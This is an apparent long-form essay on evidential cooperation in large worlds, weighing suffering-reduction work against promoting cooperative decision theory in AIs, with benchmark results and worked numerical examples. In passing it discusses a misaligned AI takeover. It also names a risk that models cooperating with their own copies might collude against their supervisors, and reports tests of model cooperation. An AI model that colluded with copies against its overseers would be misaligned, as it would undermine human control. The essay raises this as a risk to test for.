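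All of this evidence comes from humans, and the average human may be the wrong model even for a human partner. Oesterheld expects ECL to appeal especially to open-minded and philosophical agents, and to people familiar with utilitarian reasoning, game theory or AI research. Such people may be more concerned than most about welfare in distant places. But he says these considerations apply mainly to civilisations like ours. He also expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligent AIs, some of which will have values their makers did not intend. If such an AI's only goal is to produce some particular object, we can't infer anything from human compassion about whether it minds suffering.

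### Preventing conflict between AIs

The distinctions above matter because those with other values will welcome some ways of reducing suffering more than others. Preventing destructive conflict between AIs is probably among the most welcome.

Suppose two equally strong AIs with different goals could divide 100 units of resources evenly. If they fight instead, 40 units are destroyed and the winner takes the remaining 60. Each expects 50 units from dividing the resources and 30 from fighting, so both do better if they avoid fighting, whatever they plan to do with the resources. They may still fight if both try to improve their bargaining positions. Finnveden describes premature commitments as a gamble that may gain an agent a better position but risks leaving everyone with less. If each AI commits to taking 70 units before it knows what the other has done, neither can back down.

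A suffering reducer has further reasons to fear such a war. The beings who fight it or live through it could suffer, and an AI might threaten to create suffering to get its way and then carry out the threat. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by CLR, suggests that planning for war could also do harm. An AI might predict a battle by simulating it in fine detail, and such simulations would matter far more morally than the crude ones in today's strategy games.

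Vinding cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that a civilisation spread across space would probably end up in continual war. Someone who hopes for a flourishing galactic civilisation has as much reason to prevent this as someone who worries about the victims. Finnveden guesses that aliens would rather interact with cooperative agents than conflict-prone ones, and says that rival factions can both value reducing uncontroversial s-risks. Critch thinks these considerations favour broadly agreeable human values, including nonviolence.

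Not everyone gains from every way of preventing a war. An AI that is sure of winning with few losses may prefer to fight. If our person makes one AI more peaceful simply by making it give way, the resources go to whichever AI is more aggressive, at the expense of the value systems the peaceful AI would have served. She should therefore prefer methods that help both sides reach an agreement. Preventing a war could also be bad by her own standards, because an AI could use the resources saved from destruction in ways that cause suffering. The work is a convergent priority only if she can find ways to do it that avoid these effects, which may be difficult.

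### Preventing cruelty to beings outside most circles

Our person might instead work on behalf of beings whom few agents care about, such as insects or what *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* calls suffering subroutines. These are parts of a larger program, for example agents that learn from reward and punishment. An advanced AI might run them on a massive scale because they are useful for its calculations, and they might be similar enough to the processes behind pain in our brains to suffer.

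Such work could prevent an enormous amount of suffering, but relatively few partners may value the result. Concern that grew out of exchanging favours doesn't readily extend to a subroutine. Preventing its suffering may also require an AI to give up a useful method and so achieve less of everything else. Partners who exclude subroutines from their moral concern would then lose something and get nothing back. Where a harmless method works almost as well as a painful one, they would lose little, and even the mild concern that people show for bulls might be enough to give the change a positive score.

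Persuading more people to include these beings in their moral circles might increase support for such work, but not all suffering reducers expect it to reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay titled "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering".

Kindness to the weak might earn more reward than this, though the reason is speculative. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* suggests that other civilisations may already regard humanity as a defector because of how it treats animals, and may treat us badly in return. If so, helping animals could improve our standing even with agents who don't especially care about animals. But agents would have to judge others by how they treat those who can't retaliate, and we don't know whether they do.

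### Opposing the spread of life or civilisation

Some suffering reducers might conclude that the surest way to prevent suffering in space is to keep life from spreading there. That would prevent most of the good that people with upside-focused values hope to create. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry might not regret the missing happy lives, but could still regret the end of projects that existing people care about.

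Opposition to such a plan is probably common among civilisations too. Critch argues that most species that exist want to exist, and so do not want norms against existing. Oesterheld adds that some civilisations may destroy themselves or choose to stay at home, and that their values should get less weight because they have less power to shape the universe. Even if many thoughtful beings decided that life should not spread, they would tend not to be powerful partners as a result.

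The plan might also keep much less space empty than it seems to. According to an old estimate of Finnveden's, aliens would eventually reach all but about a third of the space that humanity could reach before them. If humans died out, intelligent life might also evolve on Earth again. He supposes a one-in-three chance that it wouldn't, so only about a tenth of the space would stay empty in expectation. If humanity survived but never left Earth, the share might be nearer a third. Whether there would be less suffering overall depends largely on whether those who settled the rest were kinder than we would have been.

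Trying to bring about human extinction would be even less cooperative, because it would attack nearly everything that other people value. Vinding rejects violence and thinks that successfully reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment against it.

Making the spread of civilisation less cruel is far more cooperative than stopping it. Finnveden thinks ECL might make it slightly less important to prevent extinction from causes other than AI, since aliens would benefit from some of the space we left, and slightly more important to ensure that any settlement of space goes well. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can work on protections for the beings who will live in space and still accept that upside-focused people want there to be many of them.

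### Upside-focused and downside-focused people

Finnveden considers upside-focused and downside-focused people the two clearest groups of humans whose values differ in ways that affect what they should do about the long-run future. He advises them to look for large favours they can do each other, to avoid seriously harming each other, and to choose their work somewhat less by their values and somewhat more by their comparative advantage.

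For example, suppose a downside-focused biologist would be excellent at preventing pandemics but mediocre at research on AI conflict, while an upside-focused game theorist has the opposite talents. Pandemic prevention benefits only upside-focused values, and this particular research benefits only downside-focused ones. Each person can produce 4 units for her own side or 10 for the other, on a common scale. If everybody in both positions chooses by comparative advantage, each side gets 10 units per person, rather than the 4 it would get if they all chose by values.

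The biologist cannot assume that every game theorist decides as she does. With two equally large groups of very many people, she should take the pandemic job if her correlation with the other group is more than 0.4 times her correlation with her own. At a ratio of 0.1, the lower bound of Finnveden's guess, 10 units against 4 would not be enough to justify taking it. His advice to shift "somewhat" fits this result better than a rule of always taking the job one does best.

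The same advice applies to struggles over which values will shape the future. Finnveden thinks that someone who has focused on spreading one value system, or on gaining power for impartial ends, should become more inclusive of other universe-wide values. Our person would then put less effort into making sure that suffering reducers win and more into reducing risks that both groups fear. Finnveden doubts that this has much effect on the most important current contests, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, because he doesn't think they are mainly conflicts between universe-wide values.

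Finnveden suggests that the total effort devoted to each group's priorities should perhaps depend on how many people who accept ECL support those priorities. He would then adjust for any group that is less common among such people on Earth than in the universe at large. An organisation devoted to reducing suffering did much of the early research on ECL, so downside-focused people may be unusually common among those on Earth who know of it. If so, the adjustment would move effort towards upside-focused priorities. It would move effort towards reducing suffering if concern for suffering is even more common among distant partners than among ECL's supporters on Earth.

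## What would be gained by having AIs cooperate evidentially

So far our person has had to guess which value systems her work would benefit. If she promotes ECL, she leaves most of that guessing to AIs that may be far better at it. Finnveden expects future actors to know much more than we do about which value systems exist. They may also control far more resources than any human does now, and they could help value systems that nobody on Earth can name. Chi and Aldred conclude that if people build very advanced AIs at all, making them cooperative towards other value systems may be important whether or not the AIs are aligned.

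Oesterheld recommends researching and promoting ECL among people, and separately discusses how to make an AI act on it. The AI's makers could work out the compromise utility function themselves and build it in, or give the AI a sound decision theory and let it find the compromise. He sees advantages in the second approach, which protects against mistakes in the makers' calculations and lets the AI stop spending resources on distant agents if it discovers that there are none.

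Oesterheld argues that an AI's original values would still matter, even though every AI that joined the compromise would promote the same function. If there are *m* equally powerful civilisations, the values that each gives its AI make up 1/*m* of the compromise, but *m* AIs promote it. Each civilisation therefore has as much total influence as if its AI had promoted only that civilisation's values, and it also gains from trade. So promoting ECL doesn't replace giving AIs good values.

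### Aligned and misaligned AI

If AI turns out to be aligned, people can take their time over ECL, and Finnveden would leave most questions about it to them. Finnveden thinks one way to help now is to make it more likely that humanity builds a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, which was already worth doing for other reasons. It might be urgent to prevent irreversible mistakes, such as rash commitments.

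If a misaligned AI takes control, humans may never be able to influence it again, so how they built it matters more. Finnveden describes two ways ECL could improve the outcome. First, the AI might treat humanity better, for example by leaving us a solar system to flourish in instead of killing us. This would take a tiny part of the AI's resources, but the AI has a reason to do it only if some distant agents want civilisations like ours to survive, and want this more than other things the AI could do for them with the same resources. Second, the AI might trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them, which would benefit those civilisations and perhaps also promote the AI's own values.

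A takeover would still be bad. ECL might give us some reason to care about the values of distant misaligned AIs, and then it would be slightly good if an AI with similar values gained control here. But Finnveden doubts that we correlate with AIs strongly enough for this to matter much. He would be surprised if this consideration made preventing misalignment less than half as useful as it seemed before. He also finds it very hard to tell which changes to a misaligned AI would be improvements.

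### The gain as a product

The gain to value system *i* from promoting ECL is roughly a product of three factors:

ΔUᵢ = Δ*p* · *G* · *s*ᵢ

Δ*p* is the change our person makes to the probability that AIs originating on Earth practise ECL well. *G* is how much more value those AIs produce with their resources if they practise ECL than if they pursue only their own aims, summed over all value systems on a common scale. *s*ᵢ is the share of this gain that reaches value system *i*. It can be negative for the AIs' own values, because the AIs give something up here and hope that distant agents will make up for it.

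The score of ECL promotion is then Δ*p* · *G* · Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, which is zero if any factor is zero. Otherwise, an enormous *G* can make up for a tiny Δ*p*, so promoting ECL can look attractive even to someone who expects to have little influence.

*G* includes only what AIs do in our part of the universe. An AI that practises ECL also treats its decision as evidence that distant AIs will help it. Our person can't treat the AI's decision as the same evidence. If the AI cooperates because she trained it to, its cooperation is evidence to her that the training worked, but little evidence about AIs that other people trained. She can expect something in return only to the extent that her own decision is evidence about what distant people do, including how they train their AIs. She therefore has less reason to hope that AIs with widely correlated decisions could bring her a return that her own choices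 could not.

### How likely AIs are to practise ECL anyway

To practise ECL, an AI needs universe-wide values, a decision theory that gives weight to correlations, and enough competence to act on both. Finnveden notes that AIs may lack universe-wide values and may not be sympathetic to ECL by default. An AI that cares only about finishing the tasks people give it has no use for help from distant agents, however well it understands the argument for ECL.

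Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI has universe-wide values, a 60% chance that it then has a suitable decision theory, and a 50% chance that it then acts competently. The probability of all three is 15%. If a research programme raises the chance of a suitable decision theory to 70%, the overall probability rises only to 17.5%, and our person is responsible for only part of that increase. The programme could also try to give AIs universe-wide values, but an AI that cares about the whole universe may want to control more of it.

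AIs may also come to a suitable decision theory without anyone's help. If they would do so 95% of the time, even a perfect programme could add only 5 percentage points. Tests of current models provide some evidence about how likely AIs are to do this unaided.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which an AI faces accurate predictions of its own behaviour or interacts with near copies of itself. 407 of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these only require the model to work out what a particular decision theory recommends. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, answers 98% correctly. The best models therefore understand these problems about as well as the test can measure.

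A model can understand EDT and still reject it, so DTBench has another 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. More capable models tend to give more evidentialist answers. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) credit Oesterheld and co-authors with first establishing this trend in 2025 and note that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between capability and rejecting the causal theorist's answers is about 0.8 across the models tested on DTBench and 0.97 among Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests.

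The scores may understate how far some models favour EDT. Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and set aside 16 as confounded. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the causal answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. Cooper thinks that EDT and functional decision theory agree on 13 of the 17 remaining questions. A preference for functional decision theory, which would also suit ECL, therefore can't explain most of these answers.

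These attitudes are not very stable, however. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked normally, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think. A model's answer may partly depend on whose opinion it defers to.

### What models do when they play

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models behaved in a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials at each level. Six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on the ground that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity of 80%, but never above 90%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random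 throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated because they expected to do better for themselves, as ECL requires. Few expressed concern for the other player's welfare. What Hofstadter called superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses.

Other results give less reason to think AIs would practise ECL well. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it very similar to their own. An AI that overestimates its correlations in this way would give resources to distant agents that would not help it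 in return.

Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with a model in which a player considering a change of strategy expects each other player to make the same change with probability *b*. Even when no player finds such a change worthwhile, each player's payoff can fall short of the best outcome in which all act alike. The shortfall is at most a fraction 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, where *n* is the number of players. If *b* is 0.9, that fraction is 10% with two players and 65% with eleven. These are worst cases, and in Hofstadter's donation game having many players made cooperation easier to justify. But the models did best against a single opponent, and ECL involves a vast number of agents.

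Training could push models away from cooperation, too. Suppose a developer samples 16 answers from a model in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. The developer grades each answer by its average score against the other 15. If half of the answers cooperate, the cooperating answers average about −0.07 and the defecting ones about 1.07. Training then reinforces defection, although the model would do better against its copy if it always cooperated.

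In a small experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, in roughly this way. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked an abstract question. Developers are unlikely to train their products on this exact game, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in more realistic training. Still, a trend towards EDT among today's models may not survive the training of later ones.

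This suggests that work on the basic decision theory may add little, unless future training would otherwise undo what models already accept. There may be more room to improve how well AIs estimate correlations. DTBench doesn't show whether a model will have universe-wide values. Cooperating with a copy for points is also much easier than giving up resources for strangers with other aims.

### How much there is to gain, and for whom

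If AIs practise ECL, the size of *G* depends on their opportunities to gain from cooperating. An AI may already have so much of what it wants that more resources would be of little use to it but very useful for another value system. Some aims also combine well. Richard Ngo imagines one society that cares most about happiness and another that cares most about meaningful relationships. The first could also have close relationships without becoming much less happy, but it has no reason to pursue them unless somebody offers something in return.

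The gains also depend on what the AIs believe about each other. An agent in Treutlein's model gains little from compromise if it expects most others to share its values. If DiGiovanni's doubts about superintelligences are justified, a well-informed AI may have little reason to trade, and making it cooperate anyway would serve other agents' values at the expense of its own.

The AIs will also choose their partners by their own correlations, which may differ from our person's. Suppose an AI correlates mainly with other AIs and gives them 90% of the weight in its compromise. The other 10% goes to evolved civilisations, a fifth of which care mostly about suffering. If no AI shares that concern, value systems focused on suffering get only 2% of the weight. They may still gain a lot where suffering is easy to prevent, but an AI can practise ECL perfectly and do very little for the agents our person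 most wants to help.

### The estimate of 1.5 to 10

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, guesses that ECL makes it somewhere between 1.5 and 10 times as important to get misaligned AI to treat distant civilisations better. These civilisations include aliens the AI might meet in space and others whose existence it could only infer. Making the AI sympathetic to ECL is one way to do this, but he sets it aside and considers a wider class of work, which includes avoiding spiteful values and preventing bad early decisions. His figure therefore doesn't estimate the value of promoting ECL.

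In his model, a person can benefit her own values by *x* units or those of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. Let *f* be the average overlap between her values and those of other civilisations, where 1 means that she cares about benefits to their values as much as benefits to her own. Without ECL, she should help the random civilisation if *x* is less than *f*. With ECL, her choice is also evidence about similar choices elsewhere. Let *a* be her average correlation with other civilisations, weighted by how far they share her values, and *b* the average weighted by how far they don't. The weight she should give to a random civilisation then rises from *f* to

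*f* + (1 − *f*) · *b*/*a*

and dividing this by *f* gives the multiplier, 1 + (*b*/*a*) · (1 − *f*)/*f*.

Finnveden thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he will end up with simple values, such as caring about pleasure, which a third of evolved civilisations might share. Otherwise he expects to have more complicated values and to care about benefits to other civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. This makes *f* about 18%. For *b*/*a*, which plays the same role as the ratio ρ, he says he is clueless and guesses one third. The multiplier is then about 2.5. It changes a good deal with the inputs:

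| Weight of a random civilisation without ECL (*f*) | Ratio of correlations (*b*/*a*) | Weight with ECL | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 18% | 1/3 | 45% | 2.5 |
| 18% | 1/10 | 26% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 1/3 | 35% | 17 |

The last row shows why a large multiplier can mislead. Someone whose values hardly anyone shares gets the highest multiplier because she cared so little about a random civilisation to begin with. She still cares less about one than most of the others in the table do. Our person may be in this position if few civilisations give priority to suffering.

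The model also assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice between their own values and everyone's, with a similar *x*. Finnveden calls this assumption "a bit shaky". The model leaves out civilisations with purely local values and those run by misaligned AIs because it assumes our decisions are not evidence about theirs. He thinks adding misaligned AIs would at most double the result. Most importantly, he gives no figure for how important the work is before accounting for ECL. If our person thought it nearly worthless, even a tenfold increase may not change her plans.

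### What she would actually do

The work is mostly research and advice, with very little persuading AIs to accept a theory. Our person could study how the weights in a compromise should depend on correlations, or whether an agent should commit before it learns what others want. She could write tests that show whether models notice when a similarity score is meaningless, and study which kinds of training make them better or worse at it. She could also advise developers on avoiding traits such as spite or a refusal to compromise, which would worsen an AI's dealings with others whatever its decision theory.

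Finnveden suggests that developers might do well to keep early AI systems away from such questions until both humans and AIs can handle them better. So the best way to help AIs practise ECL well may sometimes be to delay their attempts at it.

### How promotion could backfire

One reason for caution is that an AI that starts to think about distant agents may make commitments to gain an advantage before it understands who they are or what they will do. Finnveden thinks ECL could discourage such gambles because they are uncooperative. An AI that accepts this argument would want similar agents to refrain and would refrain itself. But he also warns that thinking carelessly about ECL could make rash commitments more likely, and an AI that understands only part of the argument might be worse than one that has never encountered it.

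An AI can also learn too much, like the player who learned from the postal worker how the others would choose. To help distant civilisations, an AI needs to find out what they value, perhaps by simulating how they develop. If the simulation also shows whether they cooperate, the AI loses its evidential reason to help them. The research that makes an AI good at ECL could therefore end its cooperation. According to Finnveden, no decision theory formalised so far rules out harm from learning information.

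For someone who cares about suffering, the most troubling danger is that the AI succeeds in serving other values and thereby increases suffering. Suppose it could fill many planets with wilderness. This is worth 10 units according to a value system with 30% of the weight, −20 according to one with 10% because the animals would suffer, and nothing according to the rest. The weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the AI goes ahead. A good compromise would compensate for this elsewhere, but it need not compensate people who are not among this AI's partners. An AI that ignored ECL and only wanted to build some lifeless object might have caused less suffering.

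Another danger is that a model that readily cooperates with its own copies might work with them against the people who supervise it. Training models to cooperate with distant agents could strengthen this tendency, so developers would have to test for it.

### Protection against a mistaken circle

Suppose we build an AI whose moral circle wrongly leaves out digital minds. Without ECL, its aims would give it no reason to avoid making such minds suffer. If it practises ECL, it still doesn't care about them for their own sake, but it gives weight to the values of partners who do.

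How much this helps depends on what the partners want and how much must be sacrificed to satisfy them. Suppose the AI needs many digital minds for its calculations and can use a painful method or a slightly slower painless one. The painless method is a loss of 1 unit under every value system that excludes these minds from moral concern, and a net gain of 30 under those that include them. The AI should then choose the painless method if the value systems that include them have more than 1/31, or about 3%, of the total weight. If the gain were only 3 units, they would need more than 25%. Value systems with a minority of the weight can therefore lead the AI to prevent suffering when doing so sacrifices little, even if neither the AI nor its makers would have thought of preventing it.

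The AI has to know about these partners, and its decisions have to correlate with theirs. It also has to be right about the facts. If it wrongly believes that software can't feel anything, it will conclude that partners who care about suffering wouldn't object to the painful method, and will use it. ECL corrects for differences in values much better than for false beliefs. It also fails if most civilisations make the same mistake for the same reasons, for instance because each profits from ignoring the minds it uses.

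Whether our person should want this protection depends on how confident she is that her own civilisation will get the circle right. In a simple case, all civilisations are equally powerful and their AIs all correlate equally. If four fifths of the civilisations include digital minds and a fifth don't, without ECL the AIs in a fifth of all regions ignore these minds. With ECL, every AI gives 80% of the weight to value systems that include them, and even protections that require large sacrifices of other values may be worthwhile everywhere. If only a fifth include digital minds, ECL spreads protections that require little sacrifice to regions that would have had none, but the few civilisations that would have protected digital minds whatever the sacrifice now give that aim only 20% of the weight. If ours would have been one of those few, digital minds on and around Earth could be worse off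 because our AI practises ECL.

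## Working the comparison through with numbers

An AI that practises ECL could make digital minds safer or leave them worse off, so our person can't assume that promoting ECL is the more cooperative of her two options. Numbers make it easier to see what the answer depends on. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) takes a similar approach to a different choice. It adds evidential cooperation to a numerical model that compares AI alignment with work on making AIs cooperative, and lets readers change the inputs in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. The example below uses invented numbers and is simple enough to check by hand.

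### Three groups of partners

Suppose our person's direct work would prevent suffering among future digital minds, and all her partners belong to one of three groups:

| Group | What its members want | Weight | Gain from direct work | Gain if AIs practise ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wide circle) | Less suffering, including that of digital minds | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |
| B (narrow circle) | Less suffering, but perhaps not that of digital minds | 0.4 | 10*q* | 100 |
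| C (indifferent to suffering) | Other things, such as art or knowledge | 0.4 | −*c* | 100 |

All gains are on a common scale. The chance that B's moral circle includes digital minds is *q*, and *c* is what C loses because resources go to preventing suffering instead of something C values.

An action's score is the weighted sum of what the groups gain, so direct work scores

0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 10*q* − 0.4*c* = 2 + 4*q* − 0.4*c*

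Suppose that promoting ECL would raise the chance that AIs practise it well by 0.03, or three percentage points. Each group then gains 0.03 × 100 = 3 in expectation, and since the weights add up to 1, promotion also scores 3. The scores of direct work are:

| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| *c* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
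| *c* = 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If C loses nothing, the two options tie when *q* is 0.25. If C loses 1, they tie when *q* is 0.35. In general, if C loses *c*, direct work is the more cooperative option when *q* is greater than 0.25 + 0.1*c*.

Group A wants digital minds to suffer less, but it has only a fifth of the weight, so it adds 2 points to the score of direct work. Direct work can beat promotion only with support from agents who may not share our person's circle. A chance of slightly more than one in four that B cares about digital minds is enough if nobody else objects.

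C's objections can quickly cancel this support. B and C have the same weight, so each unit that C loses offsets ten percentage points of *q*. If C loses more than 7.5, direct work scores lower than promotion even if B is certain to care about digital minds. But C may gain, in which case *c* is negative. If C gains more than 2.5, direct work scores higher even if B doesn't care about digital minds.

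For this reason it matters a great deal which direct work she has in mind. Suppose that three projects each give A 10 units, and let *q* stand for the chance that B values a project as much as A does:

| Direct work | *q* | Effect on C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a war between AIs | 0.9 | +3 | 6.8 |
| Protecting suffering subroutines | 0.1 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Keeping life from spreading into space | 0.5 | −20 | −4.0 |

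C doesn't care about the victims of a war between AIs, but may still want to save the resources that the war would destroy. With these numbers, preventing the war is more than twice as cooperative as promoting ECL. The other two projects are less cooperative than promoting ECL, and opposing the spread of life is worse than doing nothing.

### How much difference promotion makes

Three percentage points is a lot for one person to achieve. In the earlier illustration, a research programme raised the chance that AIs practise ECL by only 2.5 points. If one person could raise it by 1.5 points, promotion would score 1.5, and direct work would win even if *q* were zero, provided that C lost less than 1.25. If C loses nothing, then whatever B cares about, promotion loses if it raises the chance by less than two points and wins if it raises it by more than six.

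These thresholds assume that each group would gain 100, and a larger gain would lower them in proportion. The 10 units that A gains from direct work may also be a larger gain multiplied by its probability. If our person hopes to prevent a catastrophe that probably wouldn't happen, or that she would probably fail to prevent, she has to multiply its size by a small probability.

The result also depends on how she handles her uncertainty about the probability. Suppose she thinks she would raise the chance of AI cooperation by either 0.1 or 10 percentage points, and considers both equally likely. If she uses the geometric mean, 1 percentage point, promotion scores 1. If she uses the ordinary average, 5.05 points, it scores 5.05. When *q* is 0.25, direct work beats promotion by the first method and loses by the second. Expected value requires the ordinary average, but nearly all of that average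 comes from the 10-point possibility, so she needs a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

Promotion could also backfire, as Treutlein notes. If there is a 1% chance that our person's efforts leave every group 100 units worse off, the score of promotion falls from 3 to 2, which is no better than direct work that helps only A.

### When like-minded agents count for more

So far, people in every group get the same result from the example. Now suppose our person's decisions correlate twice as strongly with those of her own group as with those of the other groups, and let *q* be 0.25 and *c* be 0.

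If she belongs to A, its weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, so each group has a weight of 1/3 after dividing by the total. Direct work then scores (10 + 2.5 + 0)/3, or about 4.17. If she belongs to B, the weights become 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and direct work scores about 2.86. Promotion still scores 3 in both cases because every group gains the same amount from it. So a member of A should work on suffering directly, and a member of B should promote ECL.

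The table extends this to other strengths of correlation:

| Correlation with own group, relative to the other groups | Direct work, for a member of A | For a member of B | For a member of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 7.50 | 2.61 | 0.65 |

As the correlation with her own group increases, the score for direct work approaches what that group gains from it, which is 10 for A, 2.5 for B and nothing for C. Each group gains 3 from promotion. The row for 3 matches Finnveden's guess about other civilisations, and the row for 10 matches the lower bound of his guess about people with different values.

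With a ratio of 2, someone who moves from A to B therefore has to change careers, although nothing about her partners has changed.

Our person may not know whether she belongs to A or B, because she hasn't decided whether digital minds are in her circle. One method is to average the scores, weighted by her credence *p* that she belongs to A. Direct work then scores 4.17*p* + 2.86(1 − *p*), which is higher than promotion's score of 3 if *p* is above about 0.11. This threshold is low because direct work is much better than promotion if she belongs to A, and only slightly worse if she belongs to B.

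This method assumes that a point in one case is worth as much as a point in the other. Finnveden averages over the values he might end up with in much the same way, but warns that doing so is "by no means obvious" under moral uncertainty. The threshold also depends on the choice of scale. If she doesn't divide the weights by their total, she would score direct work at 5 and promotion at 3.6 as a member of A, and at 4 and 4.2 as a member of B. Both rankings are unchanged, but the break-even credence rises from 0.11 to 0.125.

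The choice of scale could matter much more if one of the groups were far larger. CLR's post on cooperation heuristics reproduces a comment in which Oesterheld favours betting on whichever view of correlation connects him to more agents who share his values, since more then depends on his decision. If joining A would connect our person to many more agents than joining B, the result would not show that difference after dividing by the total weight.

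Averaging also assumes that she already correlates with others as a settled member of A or B would. While she is undecided, she may instead correlate twice as strongly with each of A and B as with C. The weights for A, B and C are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and direct work scores 3.75 whatever her credence in A.

She could let her competing values bargain instead of averaging across them. Finnveden suggests that people with mixed or uncertain values can read the implications of ECL as advice on what one component of their values should bargain for. The component that counts digital minds has 1.17 points at stake, compared with 0.14 for the one that doesn't. The bargain could be direct work in exchange for a small concession to the second component, such as choosing a project that also helps the animals it gives weight to.

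CLR's post mentions the more radical option of encouraging people who are undecided about ethics to follow ECL instead of deliberating further. This would work in the first version of the example, because all three groups reach the same answer. It fails once correlation depends on the moral circle, because a person then has to know something about her circle before she can work out what ECL recommends.

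### Numbers that nobody can supply

Some inputs are easier to estimate than others. Our person can ask people on Earth whether they would include digital minds in their moral circle and what they would give up to protect them. Their answers give some evidence about *q* and *c*, though less for aliens and less still for AIs. Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about what our partners want.

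Nobody can yet estimate the weights of groups across the universe or how much more strongly our person correlates with her own group, and nobody knows how much one career changes the chance that AIs practise ECL well. Tests of current models show their answers and choices in small games, but no AI has yet had to decide what to do with a large part of the universe.

Estimates of the gain from cooperation are no better. CLR's post lists the size of this gain as an open question, along with whether economists have studied useful examples. Forethought suggests that, with enough correlated agents, each dollar an agent moves from a private aim to a shared one could lead to more than 10³⁰ dollars of spending on the shared aim. But the coauthors disagree about the size of this multiplier because they disagree about how closely decision procedures and values are correlated.

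A figure like 10³⁰ is the wrong value to enter for the gain from promotion, because Forethought's figure includes what correlated agents do everywhere, while the score covers only our own part of the universe. If our person wants to include the rest, she has to do so for both options, since her working on suffering directly is also evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. A multiplier that applies equally to both options doesn't change their ranking.

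### If the groups gain unequal amounts

The assumption that AI cooperation benefits every group equally is convenient but has little support. Bargaining theory doesn't imply it, since gains can be unequal under the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Treutlein also describes but finds less suitable for ECL, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If A could gain at most 60 units and C at most 240, C would gain four times as much as A.

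Some groups may even lose, at least in our part of the universe. In each of these cases the weighted average gain is 100, so promotion still scores 3:

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups gain equally | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An AI that would have served only C's aims now serves others too | 200 | 200 | −50 |
| The AI serves C's aims by methods that make digital minds suffer | −50 | 100 | 175 |

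In the second case, C loses what the AI now gives to others, though distant AIs may make up for this. In the third case, the loss falls on agents whose values our person may share. If she belongs to A, her values lose 1.5 units in expectation from promotion, when they could have gained 10 from direct work. The score is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to determine whether she is about to help or harm the beings she cares about.

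Correlation again changes the result. In the third case, with *q* at 0.25 and correlation twice as strong with one's own group as with the others, promotion scores 2.25 for a member of A, 3.00 for a member of B and 3.64 for a member of C. This gives a member of A even more reason to prefer direct work than when the gains were equal.

Promotion looks better if we leave A out of the calculation on the grounds that A won't join a compromise that harms it. With only B and C, each with half the weight, promotion scores about 4.1 in the third case and direct work only 1.25. But promotion does better here because the agents it harms no longer count, so a member of A has no reason to accept this result.

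Threats could make the losses larger. Treutlein shows that if players can choose threats to improve their bargaining positions, the Nash solution can leave a player worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values. He doubts that coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he doesn't rule it out. A and B would be more exposed than C, because a threat to create suffering would frighten them, and an agent with C's values could carry it out without minding the result.

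Unequal gains can also favour those who want less suffering. If ECL leads AIs to put more resources into widely shared aims, the outcome depends heavily on what those aims are. Forethought suggests that this may matter more than how highly people prioritise them, and warns that some shared aims could be worthless or bad, including sadism. In the example, A and B together have 60% of the weight. If both count digital minds, relieving their suffering is a shared aim, and AIs that practise ECL might do a great deal of it. If only A counts them, it is a minority concern with 20% of the weight. A low *q* therefore lowers the score of direct work and makes A more likely to lose from promotion.

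### What to do about a near tie

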